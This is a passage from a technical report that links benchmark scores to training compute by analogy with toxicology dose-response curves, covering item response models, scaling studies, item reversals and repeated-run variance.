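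Rasch used the logistic curve in his 1960 book on intelligence and attainment tests. He set the odds of a correct answer equal to the person's ability divided by the item's difficulty, which is the beetle formula with an exponent of 1. Taking logarithms turns the ratio into the difference θ − b. In this model, the number of correct answers contains all the information a test provides about a person's ability, no matter which items the person got right. In chapters published in 1968, Allan Birnbaum kept a separate discrimination for each item but replaced Lord's normal ogive with the logistic curve, which is easier to work with. He also added a floor to account for guessing.

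Toxicologists had already dealt with a similar floor. Some insects die without any poison, so Bliss subtracted the mortality expected from an untreated control group before calculating probits. If 25% of the controls and 62.5% of the treated insects die, the poison killed half of those that would otherwise have lived. The same arithmetic removes lucky guesses from a score on four-option questions.

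### Matching the terms

| Toxicology | AI benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Log dose | Capability |
| Organism | Item |
| Death | Correct answer |
| Log tolerance | Item difficulty |
| Share killed at one dose | Benchmark score of one model |
| Log of the LD50 | Midpoint |
| Standard deviation of log tolerance | Difficulty spread |
| Deaths in the control group | Correct guesses |

The comparison here pairs the insect with the test item. Finney instead paired it with the test-taker, listing a mental test among the possible stimuli, alongside drugs and vitamins. Both pairings work because the models depend only on the difference between two quantities. This report pairs the insect with the item because a benchmark curve sums over the distribution of item difficulty.

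The analogy between insects and benchmark items does not extend to repeated testing. An insect receives one dose and either dies or survives, so the experiment shows only whether its tolerance was above or below that dose. Bliss needed a new batch of beetles at every concentration and had to assume that the batches were alike. A benchmark gives the same items to every model, and one model can attempt an item many times, so researchers can estimate each item's difficulty separately.

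Testing every model on the same items also changes how errors appear. In Strand's second series, a dose of 64.76 mg per litre killed 88% of the beetles, while a stronger dose of 68.69 mg per litre killed 86%, presumably because the batches differed by chance. If items have sharp thresholds that all models share, a more capable model can't score below a weaker one on the same test, so scores may rise smoothly even when an unlucky choice of items has shifted the whole curve.

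A chemist can measure the gas concentration in the beetle experiment without knowing which beetles died, but researchers usually infer a model's capability from its benchmark answers. The lopsided beetle curve is therefore easier to interpret than a benchmark curve with a similar shape.

### Fixed tolerances or chance?

The smooth rise in mortality has two possible explanations. Each animal may have a fixed tolerance, in which case the curve shows how tolerances vary. Or all the animals may have the same chance of dying at a given dose, and that chance rises with the dose. Exposing each animal only once can't distinguish these explanations, because both predict the same share of deaths at every dose.

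The two explanations predict different results when exposure is repeated. Newman and McCloskey (2000), in *The Individual Tolerance Concept Is Not the Sole Explanation for the Probit*, imagine exposing a population several times to a concentration that kills half of it, with time to recover between exposures. If tolerances are fixed, half die the first time and almost none after that, because the survivors can all tolerate that concentration. If death is a matter of chance, half of the remaining animals die each time, leaving 50%, 25%, then 12.5% of the original population.

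Defenders of fixed tolerances often cited experiments in which researchers slowly infused cats with the heart drug digitalis until their hearts stopped. This gave a lethal dose for each cat, and the doses had the expected lognormal distribution. But each cat could be tested only once, so researchers couldn't tell whether its lethal dose would have been the same on another day. Trevan had already suspected that an animal's lethal dose varied from day to day, and Finney accepted that a tolerance could change between occasions.

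Toxicologists use the same curve for genetically identical water fleas and for fish caught in the wild. Newman and McCloskey also doubted that fixed differences could explain why it fits both, because the two populations should not have the same sources of variation. This argument isn't decisive, since clones can still differ in development and condition.

The pair then tested animals repeatedly, using response time at a fixed concentration as a proxy for tolerance. They exposed 40 zebrafish to the anaesthetic benzocaine five times, a week apart, and timed how long each fish took to become stupefied. Persistent differences between fish accounted for about 72% of the variance in log time that remained after adjusting for body weight and differences between trials. The other 28% was variation within the same fish. Tolerance was therefore mostly a stable property of the animal for this response.

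Lethal exposures gave quite different results. Newman and McCloskey put 360 mosquitofish in strongly salted water, and 56% of them died during the exposure or in the weeks after it. The survivors later went into water slightly saltier than the first lethal treatment, together with fish from a milder exposure that had killed none. If the lethal exposure had removed the least tolerant fish, its survivors should have lasted much longer than the fish from the milder one. Their estimated survival time was only 11% longer, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference was even smaller with the pesticide pentachlorophenol. The first exposure killed 42% of the fish, but in the second the survivors lasted only about 4% longer than the comparison fish in one tank and 1% longer in the other.

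Survivors might have been hardier to begin with but weakened by the first exposure. Newman and McCloskey thought this possible for salt, since fish kept dying for weeks after leaving it. They thought it much less likely for pentachlorophenol, because deaths stopped within eight hours and the survivors had four weeks to recover. They concluded that neither fixed tolerance nor chance fully explained the results.

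Test theory has the same ambiguity. If an item response curve gives a probability of 70% at some level of ability, each person at that level may have a 70% chance on every attempt, or 70% of them may always solve the item while the rest always fail it. The statistician Paul Holland set out these two interpretations in 1990. Researchers can rarely distinguish them using human exams, because people remember questions they have already seen.

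For the beetles, differences in fixed tolerance and chance add in the same way as difficulty spread and gradual item curves do in a benchmark. The estimated standard deviation of 0.051 is therefore an upper limit on the spread of fixed tolerances under the probit model. That spread would be 0.043 if the zebrafish proportions applied to the beetles, and zero if death were entirely a matter of chance. Strand's counts fit both possibilities equally well.

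## How do item response models link accuracy to training compute?

Training compute is the closest equivalent to a measured dose in AI benchmarking, because developers can count the operations in a training run without testing the model. In Truong and colleagues' model, capability rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, each item's success rate is a logistic function of capability, and the benchmark score is the average success rate over all items.

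### One item's odds grow as a power of compute

Write F for training compute in FLOP and log for the natural logarithm. The first step is

θ = a log F + b

where a is the capability gained per unit of log compute and b sets the height of the line. (In earlier formulas, a and b stood for an item's discrimination and difficulty. Here, item j has discrimination d_j and difficulty z_j.) With σ for the logistic function and N items, the whole chain is

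**score = (1/N) Σ σ(d_j(a log F + b − z_j))**

The line's constants a and b describe a family of models trained in the same way, while d_j and z_j describe each item. Once d_j and z_j have been estimated from earlier models, only a and b need to be estimated for a new family.

For a single item, the log-odds of success are d_j(a log F + b − z_j), which is a straight line in log F. Undoing the logarithm gives

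odds = (F / F_j)^(a × d_j), with F_j = exp((z_j − b)/a)

so the odds grow as a power of compute. F_j is the compute at which a model has an even chance of solving the item. The beetles followed the same formula, with the median lethal dose in place of F_j.

In the toy test, each tenfold increase in compute added two units of capability, so a is about 0.87. The success rate on the item of difficulty 5.4 then reaches 50% at 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. If the item's discrimination is 1, every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 7.4, and the success rate is 8% at 10^22 FLOP, 40% at 10^23, 83% at 10^24 and 97% at 10^25. If its discrimination is 3, a tenfold increase multiplies the odds by about 400, and the success rate rises from 23% at 10^23 FLOP to 99% at 10^24.

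When compute is far above an item's threshold, the chance of failure is roughly one divided by the odds of success, so it falls as a power of compute. If all items have the same discrimination, the benchmark's error rate eventually follows the same power law, because more compute reduces every item's failure rate by the same factor. If discrimination varies between items, the remaining failures come increasingly from the least discriminating ones, and the error rate falls more and more slowly.

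### Earlier routes from compute to scores

An older method passes through loss, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. Truong and colleagues describe a version by Bhagia and colleagues (2024), in which the text is the correct answers to the benchmark's own questions. A power law predicts the loss L from compute, and a logistic curve then predicts the score from the loss. With the letters changed to avoid a clash, the two steps are

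L = αF^(−β) + γ

score = c + h × σ(s(l₀ − L))

This takes seven constants, and researchers have to fit them afresh for every combination of model family and benchmark.

The two methods give different predictions for very large amounts of compute. In the loss-based method, the loss can't fall below γ, so the score levels off at a value that may be well short of 100%. In the item response method, capability rises without limit and models eventually solve every item with positive discrimination. Over a modest range of compute, the predictions are hard to tell apart because a small power of F is almost a straight line in log F. If β were 0.05, for example, the loss would deviate from a straight line by about 3% of its total fall over a hundredfold range of compute, and by about 11% over a range of 10^8.

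Owen (2024) predicted scores directly from log compute, without using loss, and found that a logistic curve linked the two most accurately, according to an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025). Owen pooled public models from different families, and families differ in how much capability they get from the same compute.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, linked compute to benchmark scores through an intermediate capability score. They collected standard benchmark results for 77 models from 21 families and used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of scores that vary most between models. The first combination, close to a general average, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together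 accounted for about 97%. Within each family, the first combination rose linearly with log compute, with an R² (the share of variance the fitted line accounts for) above 0.9. They then used a logistic curve to link the three combinations to the score on a new benchmark.

In their usual test, Ruan and colleagues fitted the logistic curve to 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B and used it to predict the scores of 30 larger ones. They included tasks on which earlier researchers had reported sudden jumps in performance. With many more models plotted, the jumps became smooth S-shaped curves, and the capability scores predicted performance much better than training compute did. The team also published its fitted curves in advance and later found that they accurately predicted the scores of 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B.

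### What 6,612 checkpoints show

Truong and colleagues replaced the capability scores with abilities estimated from individual items. Their models come from DataDecide, a set of training runs designed to show which mixture of training data works best. The runs cover 25 mixtures and 14 model sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with several saved copies (checkpoints) from each run. All 6,612 checkpoints answered the same 37,682 multiple-choice questions from 10 benchmarks, for a total of about 249 million responses.

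The researchers used five randomly chosen mixtures to estimate the difficulty and discrimination of every item. For the other 20, they estimated each checkpoint's ability from 50 items per benchmark, choosing each item to be informative given the checkpoint's earlier answers. That is 500 items across the ten benchmarks, or 1.3% of the total. The paper's headline figure of a 99.9% reduction seems to compare the 50 items for one benchmark with the number of items in all ten.

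The main version of the method uses the probability that a model assigns to the text of the correct choice, adjusted for length, instead of marking answers right or wrong. This probability can rise steadily while the model still prefers a wrong choice, so it contains information that right-or-wrong marks don't. In simulations, probabilities from two test-takers were enough to recover item difficulties almost perfectly, while right-or-wrong marks required 64 or more test-takers, although the simulated probabilities had very little noise. The item curves in this version therefore describe the probability of the correct text and are only indirect evidence about accuracy.

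The researchers also fitted the straight line between ability and log compute to far fewer points than there were checkpoints. They used only the final checkpoints for each model size, because developers vary the learning rate during training, which makes the compute behind a half-finished run hard to compare with that behind a finished one.

They judged the method by a practical choice that developers face. Given results from small models, which of two data mixtures will score higher at 1 billion parameters? The 20 test mixtures form 190 pairs, and the measure of success was the share of pairs ranked correctly. The results fell into three groups:

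| Benchmarks | Item response method using probabilities |
|---|---|
| ARC Easy, ARC Challenge, MMLU | Level with the older route through loss, also using probabilities |
| CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA, PIQA, SocialIQA | More reliable than the other methods |
| BoolQ, HellaSwag, WinoGrande | No useful prediction |

Truong and colleagues attribute the three failures to items that are too alike in difficulty and discrimination, so each reveals little about ability. This explanation seems incomplete, because items of identical difficulty can still finely separate models whose ability is near that difficulty if the items discriminate well. Low discrimination, noise or a poor match between the items and these small models must also contribute. BoolQ, for instance, offers only two choices, so random guessing gets about half the items right.

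#### Predicting hard items from easy ones

If one ability governs all the items, a model's results on the easy ones should predict its results on the hard ones. The researchers split each benchmark into an easy half and a hard half, based on the average probability that models gave to the correct choice. They estimated each checkpoint's ability from the easy half alone, then combined it with the known parameters of the hard items to predict the curve for the hard half. They report that the predicted curves closely matched the actual ones. Abilities estimated on ARC Easy also predicted the curve on ARC Challenge, a harder set of science questions.

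This experiment does test the item response model, but less strictly than it seems to. The hard items' parameters came from other models that had already attempted them, so the method can't predict scores on a benchmark that no model has taken. Abilities on ARC Easy and ARC Challenge correlate at 0.99, but the checkpoints differ 250-fold in size, and a general advantage for larger models would produce a high correlation between almost any two related tests. All the models are also small by current standards, so the experiment can't show whether the same line holds for frontier models.

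A smaller experiment applied the item curves to repeated attempts, which use compute when answering instead of during training. If p_j is the chance of solving item j in one attempt, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p_j)^k, and the benchmark score is the average of this over items. Twelve models attempted 120 questions up to 2,500 times each. With data from only 50 attempts per question, item curves gave more accurate predictions than raw success rates for nearly every combination of model and benchmark. The chance that every attempt at an item fails falls exponentially with k, but the average of this chance over a benchmark with many extremely hard items can fall much more slowly, following a power law.

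### Whole benchmarks in place of items

Results for individual items are often unavailable, so Ho and colleagues apply the logistic curve to a whole benchmark at once:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The scores cover only about a fifth of the possible pairings of 179 models with 38 benchmarks. Models with scores on several of the same benchmarks link the rest, which puts a 2023 model and a 2025 model on the same scale even if they share no benchmark. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses this method with different units.

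The equation has no term for compute or date, so the relation between capability and compute has to be estimated separately. Ho and colleagues estimated it as C = k log F + b within model families that share a training recipe, where k corresponds to a above. The last column of the table, calculated from their values, gives the increase in compute that would add 1.05 units of capability if training methods stayed the same. This is the gap between the original GPT-4 and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting.

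| Models used | k | Capability gained per tenfold compute | Compute multiple for the GPT-4 to GPT-5 gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.41 | 340 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 190 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 6,300 |
| Average of the three | 0.168 | 0.39 | 520 |
| All models pooled | 0.22 | 0.51 | 120 |

The pooled value is probably too high, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better training methods, so the estimated effect of compute includes some of the benefit of better methods. The family values avoid this problem, but each is based on four models. The researchers could not explain the low value for LLaMA 3.1 and trusted it less than the other two. Because k is in an exponent, a modest difference in the slope of the line produces a thirtyfold difference in estimated compute.

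The calculation also assumes that better training methods raise the line without changing its slope, k. If k changes, a new method could help more at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21. Ho and colleagues didn't have enough data to check this assumption.

The power law also applies to whole benchmarks, where the odds of the score grow as F^(α × k). On a benchmark with a slope α of 5, raising the score from 10% to 90% would take 81 times as much compute if k is 0.20 and about 1,500 times as much if k is 0.12.

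Ho and colleagues interpret α as a sign of how widely question difficulty varies. But Kearns assumes that all the questions in a test are equally hard and still derives almost the same equation, with an added floor for guessing.

### Adding several capabilities to model size

Kearns objects to both ways of estimating capability. Psychologists' methods don't account for model size, so the main "ability" they find may mostly reflect size. The combinations of scores used by Ruan and colleagues don't separate out the quirks of a single benchmark, such as an awkward answer format, so those quirks are counted as capability. Kearns proposes a statistical model in which an AI model's size influences several hidden capabilities, which in turn influence its scores, with an error term for each benchmark.

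The data cover 4,395 openly available language models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of tasks chosen because earlier models did worse than the average human rater. Model size alone, measured by the number of parameters and ignoring the amount of training text, predicts these scores poorly. Logistic curves against log size explained 12% of the variance on a logic puzzle about who is lying and 52% on a task about humorous misspellings of names, with the other tasks in between.

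To compare the methods, Kearns held out one task at a time, fitted each method to the weakest 80% of models on that task and predicted the rest. The combined model beat the method of Ruan and colleagues on 12 of the 19 tasks. Its average squared error in log-odds was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for their method and 3.56 for size alone. The difference between the first two could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). Using some estimate of capability clearly helps, but this experiment doesn't show which estimate is best.

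When Kearns analysed raw scores without size, one dominant factor accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared. In the combined model, which includes size, the largest three factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%, and the thesis concludes from this that the dominant factor was an illusion. But the combined model also converts scores to log-odds, with an allowance for guessing. A version with this conversion but without size gave almost the same split, at 41%, 37% and 14%. The dominant factor therefore appears to have broken up mainly because of the change of scale, with size making little difference.

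### Is the straight line a fact or a choice of scale?

Capability has no natural unit, so Ho and colleagues could double every capability and difficulty and halve every slope, or add a constant to every capability and difficulty, without changing any predicted score. They fix the scale by setting WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. Rescaling or shifting capability keeps a straight line straight, so this choice doesn't affect the claim that capability is linear in log compute.

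Other changes of scale do bend it. On Rasch's original scale, before taking logarithms, the toy models A to E have abilities of about 2.7, 20, 150, 1,100 and 8,100 instead of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. Every predicted score stays the same, but each tenfold increase in compute now multiplies ability by 7.4 instead of adding two units. Benchmark results therefore can't settle whether these models show steeply diminishing returns to compute, as they do on the logarithmic scale, or ability that grows almost in proportion to compute, as on Rasch's original scale.

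An analyst could define a model's capability as the log compute that a Llama 2 model would need to match it. Llama 2's capability would then be a straight line against log compute by definition. Ruan and colleagues use a milder version, converting their capability scores into Llama 2 FLOP to make the axis easier to read.

Two of the findings above are straight lines against log compute, but on different scales. Ruan and colleagues used weighted sums of raw scores, which can't go above a fixed maximum, while Truong and colleagues used abilities on the log-odds scale, which has no maximum. If items follow logistic curves, one scale is a curved function of the other, so the two lines can't both be exactly straight. Both can look straight over a limited range, though. A straight line fitted to evenly spaced points between 10% and 90% on a perfect logistic curve has an R² of 0.99, so an R² above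 0.9 can't show which scale is right.

The capability scale is not completely arbitrary, however. Suppose every item's curve must have the same shape, shifted left or right according to the item's difficulty. If the items cover many levels of difficulty, the only changes to the scale that preserve this property are shifting and stretching it. Relabelling the capability axis can always make a single item's curve look logistic, but the same relabelling has to work for thousands of other items. Whether any scale achieves this is an empirical question, and so is whether capability on such a scale, if one exists, is linear in log compute.

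Linking accuracy to training compute this way assumes that an item's log-odds of success are linear in capability and that capability is linear in log compute. Researchers can check both assumptions without estimating capability by plotting each item's log-odds against log compute within one model family. If the assumptions hold, every item should give a straight line, and the lines should be parallel if all the items have equal discrimination. A bend shared by all the items would mean that capability isn't linear in log compute on the logistic scale. Bends that differ from item to item would mean that no single capability scale fits them all. On multiple-choice tests, the analyst must first allow for guessing, which keeps a weak model's log-odds on four-option items near −1.1, however weak the model is.

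Comparing model families provides a further check. Their lines may differ in slope and height, but any change of scale needed to straighten one must also straighten the others. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the true relation may not be linear, and four models per family are too few to detect a gentle curve.

A predicted score of 60% means the same thing whatever scale is used for capability. The published forecasts that held up on 20 newer models and the curves for hard items predicted from easy ones are therefore better evidence for the chain than any straight line on a chart. Neither shows what happens at much larger amounts of compute, where the item response method predicts that scores approach 100% and the route through loss allows them to level off below that.

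## Do single items really flip from failed to solved?

Item response models assume that every item's success rate rises along a logistic curve as model capability increases. The running-total account also assumes that each item's rise is short compared with the rise of the whole benchmark. Checking either claim takes more data than most benchmark results contain. The same model may get an item right on one attempt and wrong on another, so researchers need many answers from each of several models of increasing capability to plot that item's curve.

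### Tracing an item across six models

Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, collected such answers with a method they call BSDProbe. They had each of six Qwen3 models from the Chinese company Alibaba, with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, answer every item 20 times. They repeated this with the older Qwen2.5 family and with a group of Llama, GLM and DeepSeek models. The items came from six benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K, MATH (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science questions with four options), and two sets of short factual questions, PopQA and TriviaQA. The researchers ranked the models by their overall accuracy on each benchmark.

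Suppose the six models answer an item correctly 0, 2, 0, 10, 18 and 20 times out of 20. The method first removes any drop by averaging, so the 2 and the following 0 both become 1. It then spaces the six models evenly from 0 to 1 and joins their success rates with straight lines. The item's position is the point where the line has completed half its rise, which is 0.60 here, at the fourth model. Its width is the distance between the points where the line has completed 25% and 75% of its rise. Those points are 0.49 and 0.73, so the width is about 0.24. An item that jumps from 0 to 20 between two neighbouring models has a width of 0.1, the smallest possible value, and an item that climbs in equal steps has a width of 0.5.

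These widths are based on steps between models, not on differences in capability. On GSM8K, the two smallest Qwen3 models are 17 percentage points apart and the two largest have the same score, yet each gap counts as one step. A width also depends only on where an item's gain happens, not on its size. An item that goes from 0 correct answers to 1 at the last model has the same width of 0.1 as a complete flip.

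To separate such cases, Hu and colleagues gave each item a weight that cannot exceed its gain. Among the items that rise along the Qwen3 line, transitions are similarly narrow on TriviaQA and PopQA, but the average weight is 0.70 on TriviaQA and 0.44 on PopQA. The rising TriviaQA items must therefore gain at least 70 percentage points on average from one end of the line to the other, which is close to the flip that the running-total account requires.

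GPQA has the widest transitions for all three lines of models. Its Qwen3 scores only rise from 29% to 58%, and 29% is barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

Many items show no transition. On PopQA, 61.93% of items have a completely flat fitted line across the six Qwen3 models. The strongest of these models scores only 28%, so all six probably fail most of the flat items. The models are all small by current standards, and the researchers turned off Qwen3's "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering. More capable models might well solve many of these items, so a flat line may be only the start of a rising curve. A flat line can also hide a decline, because the fit averages away drops and so makes an item on which results only get worse look flat.

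### Items that go backwards

Hu and colleagues tested for reversals separately, using the original counts. They compared a fit that lets success rates rise or fall with one that only lets them rise, then simulated items with no true reversals to see how much the two fits differ by chance. They flagged an item if a difference at least as large as the observed one would occur by chance at most 5% of the time.

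| Benchmark | Flagged, Qwen3 | Flagged, Qwen2.5 | Flagged, mixed families |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 56% | 48% | 58% |
| MMLU | 32% | 27% | 31% |
| TriviaQA | 25% | 26% | 37% |
| PopQA | 20% | 20% | 27% |
| GSM8K | 9% | 4% | 28% |
| MATH | 8% | 4% | 7% |

False alarms could account for the 4% figures, but not for the much higher rates on GPQA. A flag shows that success on the item does not rise steadily along that particular line of models and that chance variation in the 20 answers is unlikely to be the reason, but it doesn't identify the actual cause.

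Sometimes the item is faulty. One flagged GSM8K problem asks how many reports a man staples between 8 AM and 11 PM at a rate of 30 every 15 minutes. The correct answer is 1,800, but the answer key has 360, as if he had stopped at 11 AM. Qwen3-1.7B gave 360 in 19 of its 20 answers. The three largest models gave 1,800 every time, and the grader marked all 60 answers wrong. A TriviaQA question about the largest cocoa producer in Africa has Ghana as its only accepted answer, so the larger models are marked wrong for answering Ivory Coast. The paper prints one flagged item from each benchmark, and all six have a defect in the question or the marking. But they were chosen as illustrations, so we can't use them to estimate what share of flagged items is faulty.

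Guessing probably explains part of the GPQA rate. A weak model that consistently picks one option will get some items right 20 times out of 20 by luck, and a stronger model with partial understanding may get them wrong. Such luck is rare on MATH, where the model has to produce the answer. The GPQA flags also depend heavily on which models are included. When the researchers kept only three of the six Qwen3 models, 24 to 34% of GPQA items changed status, compared with 6 to 7% on MATH.

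Luck in training is another possible cause, and averaging 20 answers from the same model doesn't remove it. Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, measured it with BERT, an early Google language model small enough to train repeatedly. They trained ten copies of each of five sizes from different random seeds, then fine-tuned every copy five times, which gave 50 models per size. On MNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another, two medium-large models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed had almost the same accuracy but disagreed on about 8% of the items. Comparing one such model with one of the largest size would have shown the larger one doing worse on 4.5% of items and better on 7%, but most of those differences would have been noise.

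Some true reversals remained after averaging over the 50 models. To estimate how many, Zhong and colleagues mixed models of both sizes into two equivalent groups and counted the reversals that appeared between those groups by chance. Going from the smallest BERT to the largest raised overall accuracy on MNLI by 10 percentage points but lowered accuracy on at least 4% of the items. Across the three tasks they studied, the lower bound for these two sizes ranged from 1 to 4%.

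Faulty labels account for some of these reversals. One of the researchers checked the labels of items that the smallest models nearly always got right and the largest nearly always got wrong, along with the labels of other items, without knowing which were which. On MNLI, 66% of the reversing items had clearly correct labels, compared with 86% of the others. The team found no pattern in the correctly labelled reversing items.

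The 4% from BERT and the roughly 30% from MMLU are not directly comparable, because the tasks and models differ and the BERT figure is only a lower bound. Each Qwen3 model comes from a single training run, so some of the Qwen3 reversals would probably disappear if the developers trained every size 50 times and averaged the results.

Faults can also make an item look harder than it is, without any reversal. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes repairs to Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out in a computer terminal. After the repairs, the average pass rate rose from 5% to 80% on one programming task and from 5% to 67% on another. It fell from 53% to 37% on a third task, because the broken version had accepted wrong outputs. Anyone who estimated difficulty from the original results would have rated the first two tasks among the hardest.

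### Opposite trends that cancel

Scattered reversals slow the rise of a benchmark score, but many reversals at the same level of compute could hold it flat. Wu and Lo (2024) argued in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that this happens on tasks where accuracy stays level over a long range of compute and then rises suddenly.

Wu and Lo tested 56 models from many families on multiple-choice questions and used a measure finer than right or wrong. A model that gives probability p to the correct choice, relative to the other listed choices, scores −(1 − p)² on the question. The score is 0 for complete confidence in the correct choice and −0.56 for an even split between four options. For MMLU, they sorted the 14,042 questions into ten groups, from easiest to hardest, by each question's average score among models trained with less than about 3 ×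 10^22 FLOP, roughly where accuracy starts to climb.

Performance on the hardest questions first fell with compute and then rose, in a U shape. Performance on the easiest questions rose, fell and then rose again. The two trends roughly cancelled at low compute, so the overall score hardly moved. It started to climb at about the time performance on the easy questions began its second rise. Five other tasks with sudden climbs showed the same pattern, some more clearly than others.

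Wu and Lo explain the results on hard questions by arguing that a little understanding can mislead a model. In one MMLU question about the direction in which heat doesn't flow, the correct choice is from cold to hot without external energy. Small models gave that choice an average probability of 18% and gave 29% to the opposite direction, which would be correct if the question lacked the word "doesn't". For the easy questions, Wu and Lo point to double descent, a known pattern in which a neural network's test error falls, rises and then falls again as the network grows.

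The sorting method may explain at least part of the pattern more simply. Models this small can't reliably answer most MMLU questions, so their preferences between options are largely arbitrary, though related models may share them. Sorting questions by these models' scores puts those where the preferred option happens to be right in the easiest group and those where it happens to be wrong in the hardest. As models become more confident in these arbitrary preferences, scores rise in the easiest group and fall in the hardest. When later models lose the preferences, both groups move back towards the average, and both improve once the models learn the answers. For example, one question in the easiest group asks which product is made from cacao seeds. In the Pythia family of open models, the probability of "chocolate" rises from 37% at 70 million parameters to 71% at 160 million, then falls to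 32% at 1 billion. It seems unlikely that the 160-million-parameter model had learned the answer and the 1-billion-parameter model had not. Sorting the questions with one set of models and drawing the curves with another would help to separate the two explanations.

Wu and Lo did not find this pattern on ARC, HellaSwag or a third task where accuracy improves steadily with compute. When they used accuracy instead of probabilities, the easiest group of questions still rose, dipped and rose again, but the hardest groups fell to almost zero and mostly stayed there, well below the guessing rate. Scored as right or wrong, many hard questions therefore look like flat items with a small early drop.

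If the cancellation is real, a benchmark curve on these tasks could start flat for either of two reasons. The score could stay low because few items have low thresholds, as in the running-total account, or it could stay level because gains and losses balance. The average score would look the same in both cases.

### One skill or many?

An item might flip abruptly because it depends on a single skill that a model either has or lacks. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that language models learn many such skills, starting with those most often useful. Borrowing terms from genetics, they called a prediction monogenic if it depends on one skill and polygenic if several skills each improve it a little.

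The researchers first built an artificial task to show that the idea can work. It had 500 subtasks, some common and some rare, and each required the network to work out whether a particular set of three bits contained an odd or even number of ones. The error on each subtask stayed high until the training data or network reached a certain size, which differed between subtasks, and then fell abruptly. The average error across subtasks fell smoothly. This is a clear example of the running total, but the researchers had designed the subtasks to be independent and all-or-nothing.

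The pattern was less clear in ordinary text. Michaud and colleagues measured how well Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters (not counting word embeddings) predicted about 10 million tokens, which are words or parts of words. For some tokens, the error fell at a single model size, as a monogenic prediction should. More often, it fell at several sizes.

On this view, an item's response curve is a running total of skills, just as a benchmark's curve is a running total of items. The curve is steep if the item needs one skill, or several that models acquire at about the same scale, and gradual if the skills arrive far apart. This would explain why items differ in discrimination, but the evidence is thin. The researchers noted that, with only one training run per model size, an apparent flip could be chance, and that smooth learning might be a simpler explanation than many hidden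 steps. A gradual fall in prediction error also need not mean a gradual curve for a benchmark item, because the item's mark changes only when the model's answer does.

The BERT experiment, which marked answers right or wrong and repeated the training, offers a little more evidence that accuracy on single items rises gradually. Among items on which the medium-sized models were about equally accurate, those with larger gains from the smallest models to the medium-sized ones also tended to have larger gains from the medium-sized models to the largest. The correlations were weak, between 0.03 and 0.33, but always positive. This is consistent with accuracy on an item rising over more than one step in model size.

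### The same score in two ways

Repeated answers from a single model can also show whether items have sharp thresholds. A model that scores 50% might solve half the items every time and never solve the others, or it might solve every item half the time. Only the first case has the sharp thresholds of the running-total account.

Let p_i be the model's chance of solving item i in one attempt and p the average over all items, which is the benchmark score. Pick an item at random and let the model attempt it once. The mark is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, so its variance is p(1 − p). This variance has two parts:

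p(1 − p) = Var(p_i) + average of p_i(1 − p_i)

The first part comes from differences between items and the second from chance within each item. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) uses the same split to separate two kinds of error in benchmark results. The between-item share is

**share = Var(p_i) / (p(1 − p))**

For example, if a model always solves five of ten items and always fails the other five, its score is 50%, Var(p_i) is 0.25 and the share is 100%. If it solves each item half the time, its average score is still 50%, but the share is 0. If its success rates are 0, 0, 20, 20, 50, 50, 80, 80, 100 and 100%, the average score is again 50%, Var(p_i) is 0.136 and the share is 54%.

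The share also shows how steep the items are compared with the benchmark. If all items have logistic curves with discrimination a, a small gain in capability raises each success rate in proportion to a × p_i(1 − p_i). It therefore raises the score in proportion to a times the average of p_i(1 − p_i), which is a × (1 − share) × p(1 − p). In log-odds, this becomes

slope of the benchmark = a × (1 − share)

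With a share of 50%, the items are twice as steep as the benchmark curve at that point, and with a share of 75%, they are four times as steep. The earlier example of discrimination 2 and difficulty spread 1 has a share of 40% at its midpoint. This gives the benchmark curve a slope of 1.2, close to the 1.21 found by matching the steepness there.

### Repeated runs of recent models

Several recent benchmark papers contain enough detail to calculate the share of items with mixed results. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) tests whether models can turn programming problems into formal specifications. GPT-5.3-Codex attempted its 581 problems three times each. It solved 202 every time, 142 never, and 237 (41%) only some of the time. If every problem had a 50% chance of being solved on each attempt, about 73 would have been solved every time and another 73 never, so the problems clearly differ in difficulty.

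In *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), a set of 200 multiple-choice questions about a scientific simulation program, GPT-5.1 got 42 right in all four runs and 40 wrong in all four. Its results on the other 118 changed from run to run. *Bank-World* (2026) had several models attempt 25 banking tasks eight times each. It reports how often two attempts at the same task would both succeed, which estimates the average of p_i² and lets us calculate Var(p_i). *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) used 64 runs per question to calculate the intraclass correlation, which is the share of variance that lies between questions. The questions came from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants with levels of increasing difficulty, and FRAMES, which tests finding and combining facts.

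With only a few runs per item, items can look more different than they are. For example, an item with a 20% chance of success fails three times in a row about half the time. The shares in the table allow for this. Where the published counts don't determine the exact value, the table gives a range.

| Benchmark | Model | Between-item share | Steepness of items relative to benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
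| FRAMES | GPT-4o with search | 74% | 3.8 |
| FRAMES | GPT-5 with search | 50% | 2.0 |
| GAIA level 2 | GPT-4o | 66% | 3.0 |
| GAIA level 3 | GPT-4o | 30% | 1.4 |
| Bank-World | Opus | 60–64% | 2.5–2.8 |
| Bank-World | Sol | 54–60% | 2.2–2.5 |
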